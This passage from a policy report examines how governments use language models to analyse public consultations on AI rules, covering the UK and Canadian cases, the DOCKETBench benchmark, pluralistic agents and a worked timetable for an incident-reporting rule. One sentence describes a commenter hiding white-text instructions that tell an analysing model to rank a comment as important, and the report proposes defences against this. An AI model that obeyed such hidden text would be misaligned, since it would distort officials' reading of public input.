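Using language models would still save time and money with these precautions in place. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5–4 million a year across the department. Part of the saving could pay for staff to read the comments that are hardest to sort.

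### Canada's AI strategy

Canada's government used language models to help summarise the responses to its 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy, in which more than 11,000 people took part. The strategy, *AI for All*, came out in June 2026. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) notes that participants had selected themselves and that critics said the government had introduced the strategy "without any public debate".

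These critics objected more to the type of consultation than to the software. They wanted people to argue about the choices, and even a more accurate summary could only have reported what each person sent in separately.

Models weren't necessary at this scale either. At ten minutes each, 11,000 responses would take about 1,800 hours to read, or roughly five weeks for ten officials. Using a model to save most of that time is reasonable, but a government can also have people read a large sample and publish how often they disagreed with the model. The Canadian government may soon have another chance to do this, since it said it might use AI on the answers to its 2026 survey about AI transparency.

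### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026 three researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa proposed rules for officials who use language models at any stage of policymaking. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out the principles of control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The last column applies each principle to a consultation.

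| Principle | Recommended practice | Example in a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the task, model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to work without the model | Staff still sort a few hundred comments by hand now and then |
| Rigour | Treat output as unverified, and check it against original sources | An official reads the full comment behind every change to the text |
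| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | A named official signs off the list of issues |
| Fairness | Look for people and views the model has under-represented, and draw on other sources | Staff compare each group's comments with the summary |
| Transparency | Disclose the use, more fully as it moves from wording to substance | The agency publishes the model's name, its instructions and the results of human checks |

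Fourie and colleagues don't test whether officials who follow the principles make better decisions. The principles are sensible but leave open how much checking is enough. Checking all the output against the original comments would take as much work as sorting them by hand, so officials have to choose which to check. The comments most worth checking are those about to prompt a change to the rule's text and those that fit no theme.

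The British government meets part of the standard. DSIT, its technology department, publishes a record that describes Consult and gives the job title of the official responsible for it. The government promised in a press release that officials will always review both the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. The Department for Transport requires staff to review CAT's themes, but makes a formal check of the sorting optional. A bad list of themes does more damage than a few wrongly sorted responses, but officials who don't check the sorting are less likely to notice responses that the themes don't fit.

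### Comments written with AI

There seems to be no reliable count of AI-written comments in official consultations. The DOCKET dataset runs into 2026, but Spangher and colleagues don't separate AI-written comments from others and leave detection to future work. They report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments. Some comments are probably now written by one model and analysed by another before any official reads them.

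Model-written comments are likely to get harder to detect. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed rules, most of the writing habits and ways of framing an argument in the models' comments also appeared in human comments on the same rule. A filter for artificial style would miss many model-written comments and would also flag people who write stiffly.

Few rules deal with computer-generated comments. ACUS's recommendation to label them is only advice. In May 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have made agencies check that a human had submitted each electronic comment. It did not become law. The main American comment website still accepts anonymous comments. The European Commission required registration for its 2026 consultation on high-risk AI systems, but an account doesn't show who wrote the text.

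The case for letting people use AI to prepare comments is strong. A charity with two employees could ask a model which clauses of a 300-page draft affect its members. A nurse who finds formal English difficult could describe an accident in her own language and get back a clear comment to check and send.

However, a model might leave out the nurse's story. In the experiment, 0.8% of one model's claims drew on experience, compared with 5.8% of people's claims. Those models were writing from scratch, so a model that starts from the nurse's notes should do better. An agency can reduce the risk by asking for facts before opinions. Its form could include questions about what happened, when, and who could confirm it, with a separate box for suggested wording.

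Disclosure could follow the CRAFT idea that the model's role matters. Commenters could tick a box to say whether AI had corrected the wording, supplied arguments or written the whole comment. Dishonest campaigners would lie, so officials shouldn't use the answer to discard anything. It would mainly help them decide which factual claims to check first.

Strict identity rules would discourage comments from employees who fear for their jobs, and these employees may have some of the best evidence on AI safety. The agency could verify their identities privately and publish their comments without names.

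A commenter could hide an instruction in a document, for example in white text, telling a language model to describe the comment as especially important. Agencies that use a model to read comments should extract only the visible text and test the system against such tricks before using it.

### DOCKETBench: do models raise the points that people raise?

An agency could save some time by asking a language model what the public would think of a draft rule. Spangher and colleagues built DOCKETBench to test this, using 558 American rulemakings with 22,837 proposed provisions and 43,371 distinct claims by real commenters. They asked five models how each proposed rule should change and compared the models' claims with the commenters' claims.

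| Model | Model's claims that a person also made | People's claims that the model also made | Sided most with | Sided least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | Government bodies, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | Government bodies, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | Government bodies, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
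| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | Government bodies, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

The second column is precision and the third is recall. The last two columns show how often a model and a real commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point. "Government bodies" are those that send comments, not the agency proposing the rule.

The benchmark measures resemblance to real commenters, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that those commenters were right. The 70–82% of the models' claims that counted against precision were therefore not necessarily wrong. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims concerned a topic that people had raised but made a different point about it, and some of these points may have been good ones that everybody missed.

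Low recall is more serious for an agency that wants to replace a consultation. Even GPT-5 mini, which had the highest recall in the table, missed about 60% of what people said.

The models' comments were also much milder than people's. Only 5.1% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of human claims. Nearly 86% were requests for a modification, about twice the human share, and 60% were about procedure, compared with 16% for people. The models' comments covered 78–99% of a rule's provisions, while human comments covered 46%. An agency that relied on this output would underestimate how much opposition it would face and how concentrated that opposition would be on a few provisions.

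The models underrepresented safety arguments the most. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with only 6% of the models'. This partly explains why four of the five models sided with unions least. Other human commenters often disagreed with unions too, but less than the models did.

Telling a model to write as a union or an advocacy group raised recall by 12 to 27 points, mostly because the models wrote several times as many claims, but it raised precision by no more than 2.2 points. Giving GPT-5 three relevant facts drawn from comments on other rules raised its precision more, from 18.1% to 24.7%. The models seem to have lacked information about what each group cares about, which an instruction to imitate the group doesn't supply.

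All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Among the three OpenAI models, the share of cases in which the model sided with unions rose from 38% to 48% and then 61%, so the bias may be shrinking. Precision fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.1%. Someone should rerun the benchmark on current models before an agency relies on either trend. The real comments may be in the new models' training data, so the test should use rules whose comment periods have only just closed.

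### Agents that speak for real people

A language model can interview people about their views instead of guessing them. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested "pluralistic agents", each of which interviews one person and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. The Habermas Machine also turned people's opinions into a common text, but participants had to write their own opinions and criticisms. A pluralistic agent could take part in hundreds of discussions for one person.

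In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. Each participant tried three methods on different topics. On a ten-point scale, they rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and being interviewed by a single model that then wrote the policy alone 6.1. Agents therefore closed about half the gap between the single model and direct discussion. The paper's headline figure of 68% comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Participants rated using agents almost as fair as taking part themselves.

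These ratings come from real people, and participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But the other four members of every discussion were simulated, even when the participant spoke directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents reach the conclusion five real people would have reached together. The ratings also don't show whether a policy is good, since people can be satisfied with a bad one.

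The researchers' tests without human participants revealed two problems. In 1,000 open-ended discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the agents always agreed as soon as the discussion was allowed to end. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget, because more money for one priority means less for another. In nearly 6,000 of these discussions, an agent pulled the result closer to its person's wishes if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models had the same effect.

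A lobbyist would quickly discover these advantages. The organiser could give everyone the same model, limit the length of messages and vary the speaking order. The organiser can't easily stop a skilled participant from writing better instructions, so it should publish the discussions and let people reject what their agent accepted. About 80% of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

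The most interesting possibility for AI safety is that agents representing members of the public could discuss a developer's confidential test results, which the government can't show to thousands of people. But those people couldn't check whether their agent had weighed the evidence as they would have, so independent researchers with access to the material would have to check a sample of the discussions.

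### Simulated reactions to policy

Das and colleagues simulated the public's reaction to Canada's AI strategy. They built 3,200 artificial adults from the age, education, work and technology use of real respondents to an international survey of skills. GPT-5 mini then rated 20 of the strategy's policies from each artificial adult's point of view.

Almost all the ratings for support (99.5%) were in the upper half of the scale, compared with only 56.4% of the ratings for personal benefit. Among simulated people who had never used a digital device, 12.3% of the personal benefit ratings were that high. The researchers didn't compare any of these ratings with real people's reactions to the strategy. The near-total support is hard to believe, given the complaints about the real strategy, and it resembles the mildness of GPT-5 mini in DOCKETBench. The finding about digital devices is more plausible,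 but the model had been given information about who used them and may have applied a stereotype.

The simulated conversations show the same weakness. When an opponent and a supporter of a policy talked, the second speaker opened by agreeing in 91.6% of cases. The conversations still produced some practical suggestions. One was that payments for attending training might reduce a person's social assistance. An official can check that with a benefits office in an afternoon, so it is useful even though it came from a simulation.

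Other researchers have tried to tie simulations more closely to evidence. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict which groups an AI policy would help or harm. Asking one model about all the groups at once worked better than giving each group its own agent, and letting the agents talk to one another did not consistently improve the predictions. But another language model had extracted the right answers for these groups from published expert analyses, so the test measured agreement with experts more than with the groups themselves. Le and colleagues also cite a review of 35 studies of simulated agents. In 15 of them, the researchers had judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible.

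*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary people's proposals and ratings. For political manipulation alone, 31 possible measures can be combined in more than two billion ways, too many for any panel to discuss. The researchers adjusted a model to match people's ratings of harm and used it to search for promising combinations. The ratings show how serious people think a harm is, not whether a measure would reduce it, and the researchers estimated the costs themselves. They say such simulations should support decision-makers in early planning and never replace them.

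All these methods are best used in early planning. Before publishing its reporting rule, the agency could ask several models for objections from hospitals, unions and small developers, and give the models real accident reports so that they have something specific to work from. It might notice that the draft lacks a rule on near misses and add one before anyone wastes time commenting on the gap. The agency should leave simulated objections out of the official count of comments and publish them with the draft, labelled as simulated, so that commenters can say which ones are wrong.

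After the comment period, officials can compare the simulated objections with the real ones to learn what the models tend to miss. A model's output might well include the concern that a faulty dosing tool could keep harming patients at other hospitals, but only someone like the pharmacist can tell the agency that this has happened.

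## A worked design for one AI safety rule

Suppose the invented agency had to plan its consultation on incident reports from the beginning. A new law requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious safety incidents, but leaves the agency to decide what counts as serious, how long a developer has to report and when that time starts. No agency has tested the three illustrative plans in the table, and the numbers of comments and staff are assumptions.

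| | Urgent | Standard | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the text | Weeks 1–2: drafting, with calls to ten affected organisations | Weeks 1–6: drafting | Weeks 1–9: request for information; weeks 10–20: citizens' panel; weeks 12–24: drafting |
| Comments on the text | Weeks 3–11, with the rule already in force | Weeks 7–15, then replies in weeks 16–17 | Weeks 25–33 on the first draft, weeks 47–50 on the second |
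| Reading | Weeks 12–16 | Weeks 16–20 | Weeks 10–11, 34–38 and 51–52 |
| Meetings | One online briefing | One hearing, in week 22 | Three panel weekends, and one hearing in week 40 |
| Rule in force | Week 3, for one year at most | Week 33 | Week 65 |
| Final text | Week 22 | Week 28 | Week 60 |
| Staff | Two drafters throughout, five analysts for five weeks (69 person-weeks) | Two drafters throughout, five analysts for five weeks (81 person-weeks) | Two drafters throughout, five analysts for nine weeks, two panel organisers for 20 weeks (205 person-weeks) |
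| Outputs | Interim rule, response document, replacement rule | Draft, response document, final rule | Summary of early answers, panel report, two drafts, two response documents, final rule |

The urgent version saves 30 weeks before the rule applies but very little work, because the agency still has to read the comments.

These timetables are optimistic because they leave out legal clearance and, in the United States, White House review. The closest real rule has taken more than four years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed the legal deadline for the detailed rule and then hoped to finish by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule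 in September* (2026). In October the text was still at the White House. That rule covers many industries, while the hypothetical one might cover a dozen developers, but 28 weeks is still closer to the best case than to the likely one.

### Reasons for the choices

Every version opens with a page listing what the agency can't change, in this case the duty to report. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide to involving stakeholders in the design of AI systems, recommends stating such limits in advance so people can choose whether to take part.

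The main comment period lasts nine weeks, just over the 60 days that ACUS recommends for significant rules. The urgent version also allows nine weeks. Its rule is already in force, so a shorter comment period wouldn't protect anyone sooner.

The urgent version includes ten calls because a hospital or developer might point out in an hour that a clause can't work. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) adds that such early contacts can help an agency find out whether it has grounds to skip the comment period. The online briefing is in week 3 because developers have to comply from that week and will have questions.

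The standard version has a reply period, in which others can challenge the developers' evidence, and a hearing on any facts still in dispute. The urgent version has neither, because the reports will settle some disputes. If 30 reports arrive during the comment period, officials can count how many of the early ones turned out to be wrong.

In the major version, the panel considers how much harm makes an incident serious, and whether a quick but unreliable report is better than a slow and accurate one. It meets after the request for information and before the first draft, so that its briefing can use what people sent in. It has 20 weeks, about as long as the 137 days the Belgian panel took. The second draft replaces the reply period, and four weeks is enough time for comments because people comment only on what has changed.

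The same two drafters stay throughout, so they have heard the objections to the clauses they rewrite. They also publish notes of any private meeting within a week. The cyber incident rule shows why these notes matter late in the process. In October 2026, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, suggested that companies request meetings with White House officials about reporting deadlines and other disputed points, although the government had not released the draft final rule.

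### Staff time for 1,500 comments

Suppose 1,500 comments arrive and each takes 25 minutes, for a total of 625 hours. The time per comment is longer than the ten minutes assumed earlier for sorting because it includes reading attachments and noting the evidence. Five analysts who each read for 30 hours a week would need just over four weeks. The table of versions allows five weeks, which leaves time for about 300 replies.

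| Situation | Hours | Weeks for five analysts |
|---|---|---|
| People read all 1,500 in full | 625 | 4.2 |
| Half are duplicates, and people spend a minute on each to check for added text | 325 | 2.2 |
| Software sorts everything, and people check 10% | 62.5 | 0.4 |
| As above, but people also read 150 comments that fit no theme and 100 that may change the text | 167 | 1.1 |

The 10% check measures the software's errors but leaves most of them uncorrected. If the software had misfiled 150 comments, the analysts would find about 15 and leave the other 135 misfiled. A single letter like the pharmacist's would have a one in ten chance of being in the sample. The plan in the last row is therefore better, given how often the tools tested so far have missed unusual arguments.

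Faster sorting also saves little time. In the standard version, replies arrive until the end of week 17, so finishing the reading in week 18 instead of week 20 brings the final text forward by two weeks out of 28. The analysts' time is better spent on the hearing and the response document.

### Interim final rules

The urgent version uses an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published one on 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips. The United States restricts the export of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in data centres in other countries. To close this gap, the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

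The rule took effect the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), comments are open for 60 days, until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. The 90 days end on 17 February. If a comment showed that the threshold was wrong, BIS would have about four weeks after comments close to correct it before existing businesses had to comply.

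The invented agency can avoid this problem by putting only what can't wait into the interim rule. Developers would have to send a short alert from week 3, but a full report on causes only after the replacement rule in week 22. If commenters persuade the agency to change the requirements for the full report, no developer will have built a system for the old ones.

BIS may not have needed to act before taking comments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also from Wiley, calls the rule "long-awaited" and notes that BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its controls since 2009. But a public proposal might have led customers to sign contracts before the rule applied. A rule on incident reports doesn't have this problem, because companies can't schedule accidents to happen before it applies.

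An American agency that skips the comment period also takes a legal risk, because courts sometimes reject the claim of good cause and strike down the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explains that this is less likely if the agency takes comments afterwards and replaces the interim rule with a final one. The replacement rule in week 22 would therefore help the agency in court as well as improve the text.

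### Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and guidance

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The 2015 American law on sharing information about cyber threats has one and was due to expire in December 2026. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that three dozen business groups asked Congress to extend it for ten years. A sunset clause can threaten a law that the affected companies want to keep, and a deadline a month away leaves little time to discuss improvements.

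The interim rule on AI incidents would expire after one year. The agency plans to replace it 20 weeks after it takes effect, which leaves 32 weeks for delays. A six-month limit would leave only six weeks, and if the delay were longer than that, there would be no duty to report incidents until the replacement took effect.

A scheduled review obliges officials to look at a rule again but leaves it in force meanwhile, so it suits the final rule better than a sunset clause does. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. Officials can easily treat a review as a formality, so the agency should say in advance which figures it will publish, such as the share of first reports that developers later corrected. It could hold the review after two years, or earlier if 100 reports have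 arrived, since a review without data would only repeat the original arguments.

Details that are likely to change belong in guidance, which an agency can update without a new law. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how CISA expanded its reporting form in November 2026, while the binding cyber incident rule was still at the White House. The form now covers details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The AI agency could likewise add a box about autonomous agents to its form after two weeks' notice. It shouldn't use the form to demand information that the rule doesn't require, because developers would then face a new duty that nobody had been able to comment on.

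Guidance is also a poor way to cancel a rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule with worldwide licence requirements for AI chips, but it formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those 18 months which parts were still valid.

### Do agencies revise rules already in force?

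The main objection to acting first is that the promised revision seldom comes. Once a rule is in force, officials have other work, and companies that have paid to comply may no longer care. The best evidence, none of it specific to AI, comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers the 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of them and received some on 109. But they never issued a follow-up final rule for 64 of the 116 (55%). They issued one for the other 52, and discussed the comments in 49 of those.

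The 55% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary rules. Agencies issued 55 of the 116 rules in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, including 30 about emergency loans to small businesses, and there may have been little reason to finalise rules for a programme that was ending. If none of the 55 pandemic rules got a follow-up, only nine of the other 61 lacked one. The real number is probably higher, but we can't work it out from the overall total. Agencies also had less time to follow up on the most recent rules.

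Earlier figures show how often the text changed. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) looked at 77 major rules from 2003 to 2010 that agencies had issued without a proposal and then opened for comment:

| What happened next | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up rule with changes | 31 | 40% |
| Follow-up rule without changes | 20 | 26% |
| No follow-up rule | 26 | 34% |

Agencies revised two rules in five, mostly in response to comments, so "seldom" is too strong for that period. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, removed two requirements from its rule on screening air cargo after commenters objected, lowering the cost. But the department took nearly two years to do this, and companies would have had to comply in the meantime. In one of the 26 cases without a follow-up, 4,627 people and organisations commented on how an agency had defined a pre-existing medical condition,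 and the agency had published no reply by the time of the audit.

Interim rules on chips have changed quickly, though apparently not because of public comments. The AI Diffusion Rule was open for comment until 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced on 13 May, before the comment period ended, that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In September 2025 BIS issued another interim rule, on companies affiliated with restricted ones. Within six weeks it had suspended that rule for a year, following trade talks with China, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). An agency can clearly revisit a rule when a president wants it to, but a hospital that submits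 a good comment doesn't have that influence.

One interim rule can also lead to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on advanced chips as an interim final rule in October 2022. A year later it updated them with a second, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and asked for comments again.

ACUS recommends that agencies follow up with a new final rule that answers all significant comments, but it can't compel them to. In 2012, GAO asked the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. GAO still lists that request as open, and the budget office plans no further updates on it. This is the best argument for the one-year limit in the urgent version. Without the limit, an agency that never reads the comments would keep its rule instead of losing it.

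### When to switch to another version

The agency should choose the standard version over the urgent one if waiting would do little harm. The standard version delays the duty to report by 30 weeks. With two serious incidents a year, the agency would miss about one report in that time, and developers might agree to send it voluntarily. With two a month, it would miss about 14, which is a much better reason to act first. The agency should also choose the standard version if its lawyers doubt that a court would accept its claim of an emergency.

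If a serious incident happens during a standard or major consultation and the developer keeps quiet about it, the agency can put a short alert duty into force at once, with an expiry date, and continue the longer process for everything else.

If the comments show that people agree on the facts but disagree about how much harm is acceptable, the agency should add a panel and a second draft to the standard version. It also needs a second draft if it wants to make changes that nobody could have foreseen from the first, such as extending the duty from developers to hospitals. Without one, an American court could reject the final rule.

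The major version isn't worth 60 weeks if early answers to the request for information show broad agreement on the value questions. The request closes in week 9, just before the panel first meets, so the agency can still cancel the panel and go straight to a draft. A legal deadline may also rule out the major version. The EU had nine months, or about 39 weeks, for its code of practice, which would have been enough for the standard version but not the major one.

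If the law itself had fixed the deadline at 72 hours, the agency shouldn't ask about it in any version. It could consult for four weeks on the form alone.
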